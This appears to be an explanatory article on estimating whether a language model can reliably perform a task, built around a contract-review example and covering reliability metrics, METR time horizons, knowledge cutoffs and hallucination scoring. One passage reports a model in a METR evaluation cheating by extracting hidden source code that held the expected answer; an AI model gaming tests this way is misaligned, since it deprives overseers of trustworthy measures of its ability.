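# Judging whether an AI model can reliably do a task before assigning it

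## What it means to judge a model before giving it a task

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and companies use them to draft letters, write software and work through files that their staff don't have time to read. Anyone who gives a model a task has to decide whether it is likely to do the task correctly, often before seeing any results. Judging a model in advance means estimating this from the task's requirements and from what people know about how such models work and where they fail.

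Reliability is easier to estimate for a small piece of work than for a large one. A step is the smallest piece of a task that has its own input, output and test of success. For example, a hypothetical company wants to review 400 supplier contracts in ten steps. In step four, a model must find the notice period in force and draft a cancellation letter. The input is one contract with its amendments, and the output is the letter, which passes if it applies the notice period a careful lawyer would have found.

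### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" should have a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

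The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.1* explains that a weight is a single number, which the program usually multiplies by or adds to another number. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. In training, the developer gives the model passages with the last word missing, and a separate program adjusts the weights to make the missing word more probable. The developer then trains the model further on conversations, instructions and computer code, and on the choices of human workers who compare several candidate answers.

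Ordinary use does not change a model's weights after training. Its knowledge, meaning what it can state or use from training alone, therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which events are absent from the training data or thinly covered in it. Anything specific to the job has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. For step four, the window has to hold the contract, its amendments, the instructions and whatever the model has written so far.

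Most products also connect the model to tools. A search tool fetches a web page or company document and places its text in the context window, and a code tool runs a calculation and returns the answer. Tools change what a person has to judge. For example, a model may find a supplier's new address that is missing from its training data, but whether it does also depends on the search.

The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same contract and instructions can lead to two different letters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with this randomness switched off wherever the software allowed, and outcomes still changed between runs. They list rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers among the causes.

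Anthropic's *The 4 Properties of AI*, a short tutorial from the developer of Claude, calls a model "a vastly sophisticated autocomplete". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that calling a model only an autocomplete confuses levels, because prediction is the task that shapes the model in training and tells us little about the computation that results. The essay adds that human brains also learn largely by predicting what their senses will deliver next. Knowing that a model predicts text therefore rules out very little, and someone assigning work needs evidence of whether it can do the task, such as settling a notice period from three conflicting amendments.

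### Capability and reliability

Suppose two models each get step four right on 90% of the 400 contracts. The first always fails on the 40 contracts in which an amendment has changed the notice period, and only on those. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any contract, so on a second run it fails on a different set of about 40.

With the model that fails on amendments, the company can give the 40 amended contracts to a person and leave the other 360 to the model. If it uses the erratic model, it has to check all 400 letters to find the wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents, which are models that act through tools. Two agents that fail at the same rate have the same accuracy, even if one fails predictably and the other at random. They add that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work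 without supervision.

The predictable model has this advantage only once somebody has spotted the pattern. Until then it is arguably more dangerous than the erratic one, because a second run produces the same wrong letter, which looks like confirmation. The company can also reduce random failures by running the erratic model three times on each contract and taking the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, or about 11 contracts. They may well not be independent, because a badly scanned page is likely to spoil all three runs.

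The two models differ in reliability, which is how dependably a model succeeds across repeated runs and small changes in the input. Capability is what a model can do at least sometimes under good conditions. Rabanser and colleagues stress that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be very reliable within its range. Among 15 models released over 24 months, they found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy.

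Two statistics measure the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k attempts. Pass@k is older and comes from testing computer code, where a single success is enough because a programmer can run automatic checks on ten attempts and keep the one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because an agent that handles refunds has to get each customer's request right the first time.

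Applied to the two invented models, the measures come out as follows.

| Model | Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on amended contracts | pass@k | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails on amended contracts | pass^k | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | pass@k | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Fails at random | pass^k | 90% | 72.9% | 43.0% |

The two models score the same on a single attempt. The erratic model scores higher on pass@k and far lower on pass^k. The other model's failures are easy to manage because they share a feature a clerk can recognise, but that feature can't be found from either measure, so someone has to read the failed letters.

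In practice people estimate both numbers from a limited set of runs. If a model succeeds in c of n runs on a task, Yao and colleagues count how many groups of k runs contain only successes, or only failures. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A test's score is the average over its tasks. If a model succeeds at a task in nine of ten runs, its pass^3 for that task is 84/120, or 0.70, and its pass@3 is 1, because any three of those runs include at least one success. Cubing the observed 0.9 would give 0.73, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

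Real models tend to fall between the two invented ones. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% in all eight of its attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the model would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times, so it must have done some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. Newer models also show this gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% every time.

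*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can produce solutions it does not produce consistently. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run. A buyer who sees "90%" in such a paper cannot tell whether the model solves the same 90% of tasks every time or can solve more of them, but inconsistently.

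### Three properties to check

Repeated runs take time and require a set of contracts with known answers, so the company can first consider the model's knowledge, working memory and steerability in relation to the step. Working memory is how much of the text in the context window the model can use together. The name is an analogy with human memory and does not imply that the two work alike. Steerability is how closely and predictably the model changes its output as instructed, without making other changes.

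Each can make step four fail. A statute passed after the model's knowledge cutoff may have set a minimum notice period. The letter may not reflect an amendment deep in a long file, even though the whole file fits in the context window. Or the model may leave out the one date that matters because it was instructed to keep the letter short.

All three come from Anthropic's introductory course *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, which also teaches a fourth property, next-token prediction. Anthropic lists the course at 13 lessons and three and a half hours. It teaches learners to identify what kind of surprise an unexpected output is, place the task roughly on a continuum from capability to limitation, and choose a remedy to match. For knowledge, the course places well-documented fields at the capability end and niche, local or recent topics at the limitation end.

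Jasper (2026), in *AI Capabilities and Limitations（下）*, a software developer's notes on the lessons, records four questions to ask before delegating:

- Is the field familiar, or do the training data cover it thinly?
- Is the topic recent or fairly stable?
- Does the material fit comfortably in the context window?
- Are the instructions specific, and do they leave a gap between the wording and the purpose?

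The notes also describe lessons on failures that involve two properties at once. For example, knowledge and working memory conflict when a supplied document contradicts what the model learned in training. In step four, that might produce a letter with the customary 30 days' notice where the contract requires 90. The remedy is to say in the instructions which source takes priority.

Knowing that a model predicts the next token is less useful for sorting steps in advance, since it does so in all of them. This knowledge helps more when checking the finished letter, because fluent wording doesn't show that the letter is accurate. Anthropic warns that invented details concentrate in specifics such as names, dates and citations, and a cancellation letter consists mostly of specifics.

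Anthropic offers the scheme as a "working mental model". Neither the course description nor Anthropic's account of its teaching principles cites an experiment in which people who used the four properties foresaw failures better than people who did not, so it is a teaching scheme that has not been validated as a test. It also has gaps. Step four involves counting back 90 days from the end of a contract year, and skill at date arithmetic does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. Researchers who forecast success from ability profiles break down a task's demands more finely.

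### Jagged ability

The company can't safely assume that a language model that succeeds on a hard task will also succeed on an easier one. It could assume this of a lawyer, since one who can untangle three conflicting amendments can surely read a plain notice clause. But Mitchell explains that language models' abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on others that look similar. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse on school arithmetic once a problem contained an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190.

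The weakness in the Apple finding, which Mitchell dates to 2025, was still present the following year, though models have improved a great deal since 2025. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant detail lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on problems that a model solved at least half the time without the detail. The drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy. Because a graduate exam is not easy for people, this is better evidence that models' successes are fragile than that models fail at simple tasks.

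The better evidence that models fail at simple tasks is a little older. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up a collection of simple test sets and verified every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every set. On most of the original sets, however, the majority of apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. A company that tests a model on its own contracts can introduce the same kinds of error, so it should check a few of the apparent failures before blaming the model.

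Researchers do not fully understand why success carries over so poorly, but Mitchell describes one way it can mislead. In 2018 researchers reported on an image-recognition network that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. A model might likewise be good at finding notice periods only when they appear under a heading that says "Termination". Examinations designed for people can mislead in a related way. They are written for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet, so passing the bar exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a lawyer.

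Before it assigns step four, the company can learn some facts without running the model. Developers commonly publish the knowledge cutoff and the size of the context window, and a clerk can count the tokens in the longest contract. The company needs trials to learn how often the model fails and whether the failures follow a pattern, because both depend on how this model behaves on these contracts over repeated runs. Even good trials cover only the contracts at hand, and next year's suppliers may write theirs differently, so some failures may appear only in use. A score on similar work, a profile of abilities or the model's stated confidence might replace some of the trials if it predicts success well enough, but that is harder to judge.

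## Writing down what the step demands and how often it must succeed

Before the company can judge a model against step four, it has to write down what step four requires. For each supplier, the review has ten steps:

1. Collect the contract and every amendment in one file.
2. Turn scanned pages into text.
3. List the amendments in the order in which they took effect.
4. Find the notice period in force and draft a cancellation letter.
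5. Find the fee for leaving the contract early.
6. List the goods and data that each side must return.
7. Compare the price with other suppliers' offers.
8. Recommend keeping, renegotiating or cancelling the contract.
9. Send the letter if a manager decides to cancel.
10. Enter the outcome in the contract register.

The company leaves "Read the contract" off the list because reading alone produces nothing to check. It keeps the two parts of step four together because the letter states the notice period, so a lawyer can check both by reading the letter once. It could also split the step, since a lawyer can check the notice period before the letter is written.

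Reviewing the 400 contracts is a ten-step task done 400 times, not a single 4,000-step task. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, uses the same reasoning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The paper counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

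### The step record

The company then fills in a short record for each step. All the details below are illustrative.

| Entry | Step four |
|---|---|
| Input and output | One supplier's file; one cancellation letter |
| Facts from outside the file, with dates | The legal minimum notice period, which changed in March 2026; the supplier's address, as of last month |
| Text to use together | About 70,000 tokens: a contract of 45,000 and six amendments totalling 25,000 |
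| Instructions | Twelve drafting rules: five on content, four on format and tone, three that apply only in some cases |
| Test of success | The notice period and deadline match a lawyer's answer, and the letter follows all twelve rules |
| Cost of an error | If notice arrives late, the contract renews for a year at about £20,000 |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes, until step nine sends the letter; a missed deadline is final |

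The entry for text records its length and how much of it the model must combine. The model needs only one paragraph out of 70,000 tokens if the notice clause stands alone, but it has to combine three distant passages if the clause refers to a "contract year" defined on page two and redefined in the fifth amendment. The company records the dates to compare them with the model's knowledge cutoff.

The company should write the test of success before it sees any letters, and keep the answers where the model can't reach them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A model can also find answers without trying to cheat. If the contract file contains last year's cancellation letter, the model can copy the notice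 period from it, and the company won't learn whether the model can work through the amendments.

A clumsy sentence and a missed deadline both fail the test, but they do very different amounts of harm. The company may therefore want separate success rates for the deadline and the drafting rules. Whether a person should also read every letter depends on how the harm from errors compares with the cost of review.

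### How often each step must succeed

Suppose a contract counts as done only if all ten steps succeed, and that a failure in one step makes failure in the others neither more nor less likely. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. For the 400 contracts this gives:

| Success per step | Success over ten steps | Contracts with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
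| 95% | 60% | 160 |
| 99% | 90% | 38 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 4 |

If the company wants a task of n steps to succeed at rate R, each step must succeed at rate R^(1/n). A 95% success rate over ten steps therefore requires 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5%, per step. For high success rates, the company can approximate the failure rate allowed per step by dividing the acceptable failure rate for the whole task by the number of steps. In this example, 5% divided by ten is 0.5% per step.

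Some steps can fail more often than others. If the other nine steps are simple enough to succeed 99.9% of the time, step four can succeed just under 96% of the time and the whole process will still reach 95%. The company could also make an easy step more reliable so that a hard one can fail more often. Without evidence that the other steps are that good, 99.5% is the sensible figure to enter for step four, although it takes hundreds of trials to show that a model reaches it.

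Errors also compound inside a step. If a model follows each of the twelve drafting rules 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all twelve in only about 89% of letters. To get 99.5% of letters entirely right, it would have to follow each rule, and find the right notice period, about 99.96% of the time. The company should ask whether it needs all twelve rules before it looks for a better model.

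### When the calculation is too gloomy or too hopeful

The formula underestimates success when someone catches and repairs errors between steps. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time and a check after each step fixes four errors in five. Then only 1% of each step's outputs stay wrong, and success over ten steps rises from 60% to 90%. A model may also notice its own mistake, for instance when it comes across an amendment at step five that it left out at step three.

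It is also too pessimistic when the steps all fail on the same contracts. If 20 of the 400 files are so badly scanned that every step fails on them, and nothing else goes wrong, each step has a 95% success rate. The whole review also has a 95% success rate, because all the failures are in the same 20 files.

One error can also cause others. The formula already counts a contract as failed at its first error, so later errors don't lower the calculated rate, though they may make the failure worse. The calculated rate is too high when a flaw passes the test for its own step and then spoils a later one. For example, step three might list an amendment by its signing date, although it took effect six months later. The list looks right and passes, and step four then applies the wrong notice period.

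The company can miss this if it tests step four only on files that a lawyer has prepared. Suppose the model succeeds on 99% of clean files and 50% of files with such a flaw. If 4% of real files have one, the model will succeed on 97% of real files. To get a realistic figure, the company has to test step four on files that have come through steps one to three.

### Success on longer tasks

Some steps take a person a minute and others take hours, so the number of steps is a crude measure of a task's size. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) instead used the time a person would need for the task. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has failed yet. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard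 rate is constant for each minute of human work in the task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in any minute.

Let h be the length of task that the agent completes half the time. A task of length 2h consists of two such pieces, and both must succeed, so the chance is 25%. For a task of length t, the general formula is:

success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the same p^n formula, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Ord points out that an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is seen as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. On this model, splitting a task into steps therefore doesn't by itself make success more likely. The benefit comes from checking and repairing the output between steps.

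Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent completes with probability p, which is h × log₂(1/p). The agent reaches 80% on tasks of length 0.32 × h, 90% on tasks of 0.15 × h and 99% on tasks of about h/69. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the task about tenfold. If a lawyer needs, say, two hours for step four, a model would need an h of about 277 hours, or almost seven 40-hour weeks, to complete it 99.5% of the time.

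### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

Ord based the formula on METR's data. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it times skilled people it pays to do the same work. For each agent, it fits a curve of the chance of success against the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent usually finishes several times faster.

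The constant-hazard formula implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes the formula gives. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. Results for later models are further from the formula.

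| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from METR's older set of tasks. For a 27-minute task, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 6%, but METR's curve gives 20%. A company that relied on the formula would expect fewer than a third of the errors it would get.

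The exact numbers are uncertain. METR (2026) raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 11% after using a larger set of tasks. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first, from February 2026. The following month, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would still leave Opus 4.6 with a predicted 80% horizon of 3 hours 44 minutes. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview is second-hand, from Blockchain News.

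A few tasks can also change a horizon substantially. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon was still 59 minutes, because it solved none of the two- to four-hour tasks. But the measured 80% horizon is shorter than predicted for all four models in the table, so noise in a single estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

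METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at about 13 hours and the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. The gaps in the table suggest that the real 80% and 99% horizons are even shorter.

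### Why short tasks fail more often than the formula predicts

One possible explanation is that failures bunch near the start of a task. An agent may misread what it has to do and go wrong at once, while an agent that has understood the task has a good chance of finishing it. To test this, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ (kappa), to Ord's formula:

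success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is the constant-hazard formula when κ is 1, but if κ is lower, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes, much closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes under constant hazard.

Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. They do better than his formula predicts on tasks longer than h, and worse on shorter ones. The worse performance on short tasks is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, because they have to work far below h. For Opus 4.5, a κ of 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon from about four minutes to 15 seconds.

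That 15-second figure is extrapolated well beyond the data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, each fitting better for seven models. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but separate sharply above that. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

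The same pattern can also arise even if the hazard is constant within each task, because some tasks are harder than others that take a person equally long. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's 50% horizon over the whole set is then about 97 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, whereas a single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give 31 minutes. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths.

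In METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate for tasks of a given length is therefore a poor guide to how the model will do on any one of them.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that a curve with one result per task can't show whether hazards fall within tasks or tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs help distinguish the two. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at tasks twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes are as likely as one success at tasks more than twice as long.

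Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no model whose data clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed towards a rising hazard. The newer data gave a similar result for most leading models, but it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also assumes that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues, and METR never observed the same task at several lengths. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, so it needs an independent check. It is still a good reason not to treat Hamilton's κ as a fact about how agents behave during a task.

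For step four, other differences between contracts probably matter more than length. The model may fail more often on a short contract with two conflicting amendments than on a long one with a single plain notice clause. The company should therefore record what makes a file difficult as well as its token count.

Success rates on real work also vary widely with the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under constant hazard, doubling the length should square the success rate, which would give about 21% for the longer tasks. The estimates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from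 such data that 80% horizons on real work are much shorter than forecasts built on METR's chart suggest.

The company can't get a success rate for step four from any of these figures. None of METR's figures is for contract review. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a supplier's file may contain an unsigned amendment that nobody at the company can explain.

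## Checking whether the model knows what the step requires

The record for step four lists two facts from outside the supplier's file: the legal minimum notice period, which changed in March 2026, and the supplier's current address. The model also needs background knowledge that nobody thinks to write down, such as what "automatic renewal" means. For each of these, the company has to decide whether to supply the information or rely on what the model learned in training.

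### Why models recall common facts better

A huge number of training passages state that Paris is the capital of France, and each one shifts the weights slightly in the same direction. A small supplier's address may appear on a single web page, so training may leave little trace of it in the weights.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered better when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), a paper on reasoning about obscure subjects, Kandpal and colleagues found causal as well as correlational evidence for the link between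 document count and accuracy.

Models have grown a great deal since 2022, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that larger models still fail on rare, specialist, cultural and time-bound facts, even though they perform better on average. It reviews earlier work, so it doesn't show how often the newest models fail.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. Some facts, such as most spellings, follow a pattern that a model can learn, but others are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should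 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once indicate how many are missing altogether, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

You can use a language model to judge statements by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging an even mix of true and randomly chosen false ones. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it misjudges about half of them, and nearly all the birthdays it writes are wrong.

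This result applies to base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. That training can teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. It helps the company to distinguish facts the model could work out from arbitrary facts it can know only if it has seen them, such as a supplier's address or the number of days in a statute.

### Why a knowledge cutoff is not a clean line

Anthropic publishes two dates for many of its models. The training-data cutoff is when the training data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025 but considers its knowledge most reliable only up to January 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less about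 the last few months before the cutoff.

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview* as of May 2026, except those for Opus 5, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training-data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
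| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 |

A new model can have old knowledge. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, more than eight months after the model's reliable knowledge ended. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the gap was less than two months. By November 2026, Anthropic listed June 2026, apparently as the end of reliable knowledge, for its four current models: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

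Other developers publish one cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and doesn't indicate how well the model knows the months just before that date. Google's *Gemini models* gave January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google last updated in November 2025.

Even pages from the same developer can give different dates for the end of a model's training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for customers, gives August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, five months earlier than the developer documentation. The documentation gives August 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable, so the help page may list that date by mistake. A company that finds two dates should plan with the earlier one.

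A single cutoff date also hides differences between sources. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. The paper finds this date using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. Low perplexity suggests that the model saw the text, or something very similar, in training.

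Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff. They did the same with New York Times articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020.

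For the news articles, which don't change from month to month, the method gave roughly the dates the developers had stated. For Wikipedia, three models trained on a collection called the Pile closely matched the Pile's copy from March 2020, partly because the Pile includes that copy three times. But the RedPajamas model matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019, even though its training data included a complete copy from March 2023.

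Cheng and colleagues traced this to old copies. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new editions contain much old material. The software developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from sites that had copied it.

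The models in these experiments are several years old, and developers may clean their data better now. Perplexity also shows which version of a page the model predicts best, and the model's answer to a question may not match that version. But the cause Cheng and colleagues found probably remains, because the web holds more pages about an old rule than about its replacement. They give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

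### Why models guess when they don't know

A gap in knowledge would do little harm if the model always admitted it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong, and one gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

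They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when p is greater than t. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering at different confidence levels.

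| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The company can work out its own threshold in the same way. Suppose a right answer saves £200 of a lawyer's time, a wrong one costs £20,000 because the contract renews, and "I don't know" means the lawyer does the work as before. A wrong answer then costs 100 times what a right one saves. Setting t/(1 − t) to 100 gives a threshold of about 99%, so the model should answer only when it is at least that likely to be right.

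Putting this threshold in the instructions takes little effort and may help, but the model can follow it only if it can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do this. Their explanation is also theoretical, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinates less.

### What tests of factual recall measure

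Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. One question asks which Privy Council case decided in 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The models have no search tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

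With c, p, i and a for the number of answers in each of these groups, the test reports three figures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures how much the model knows. The hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The index combines them by subtracting one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the model's expected score only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

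The next table gives results from the test's launch in November 2025. The models tested have since been replaced, but their results show why a buyer needs more than one number. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Opus 4.1 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers, as a share of right and wrong ones |
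|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered many more incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index score of the 36 models, at just 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

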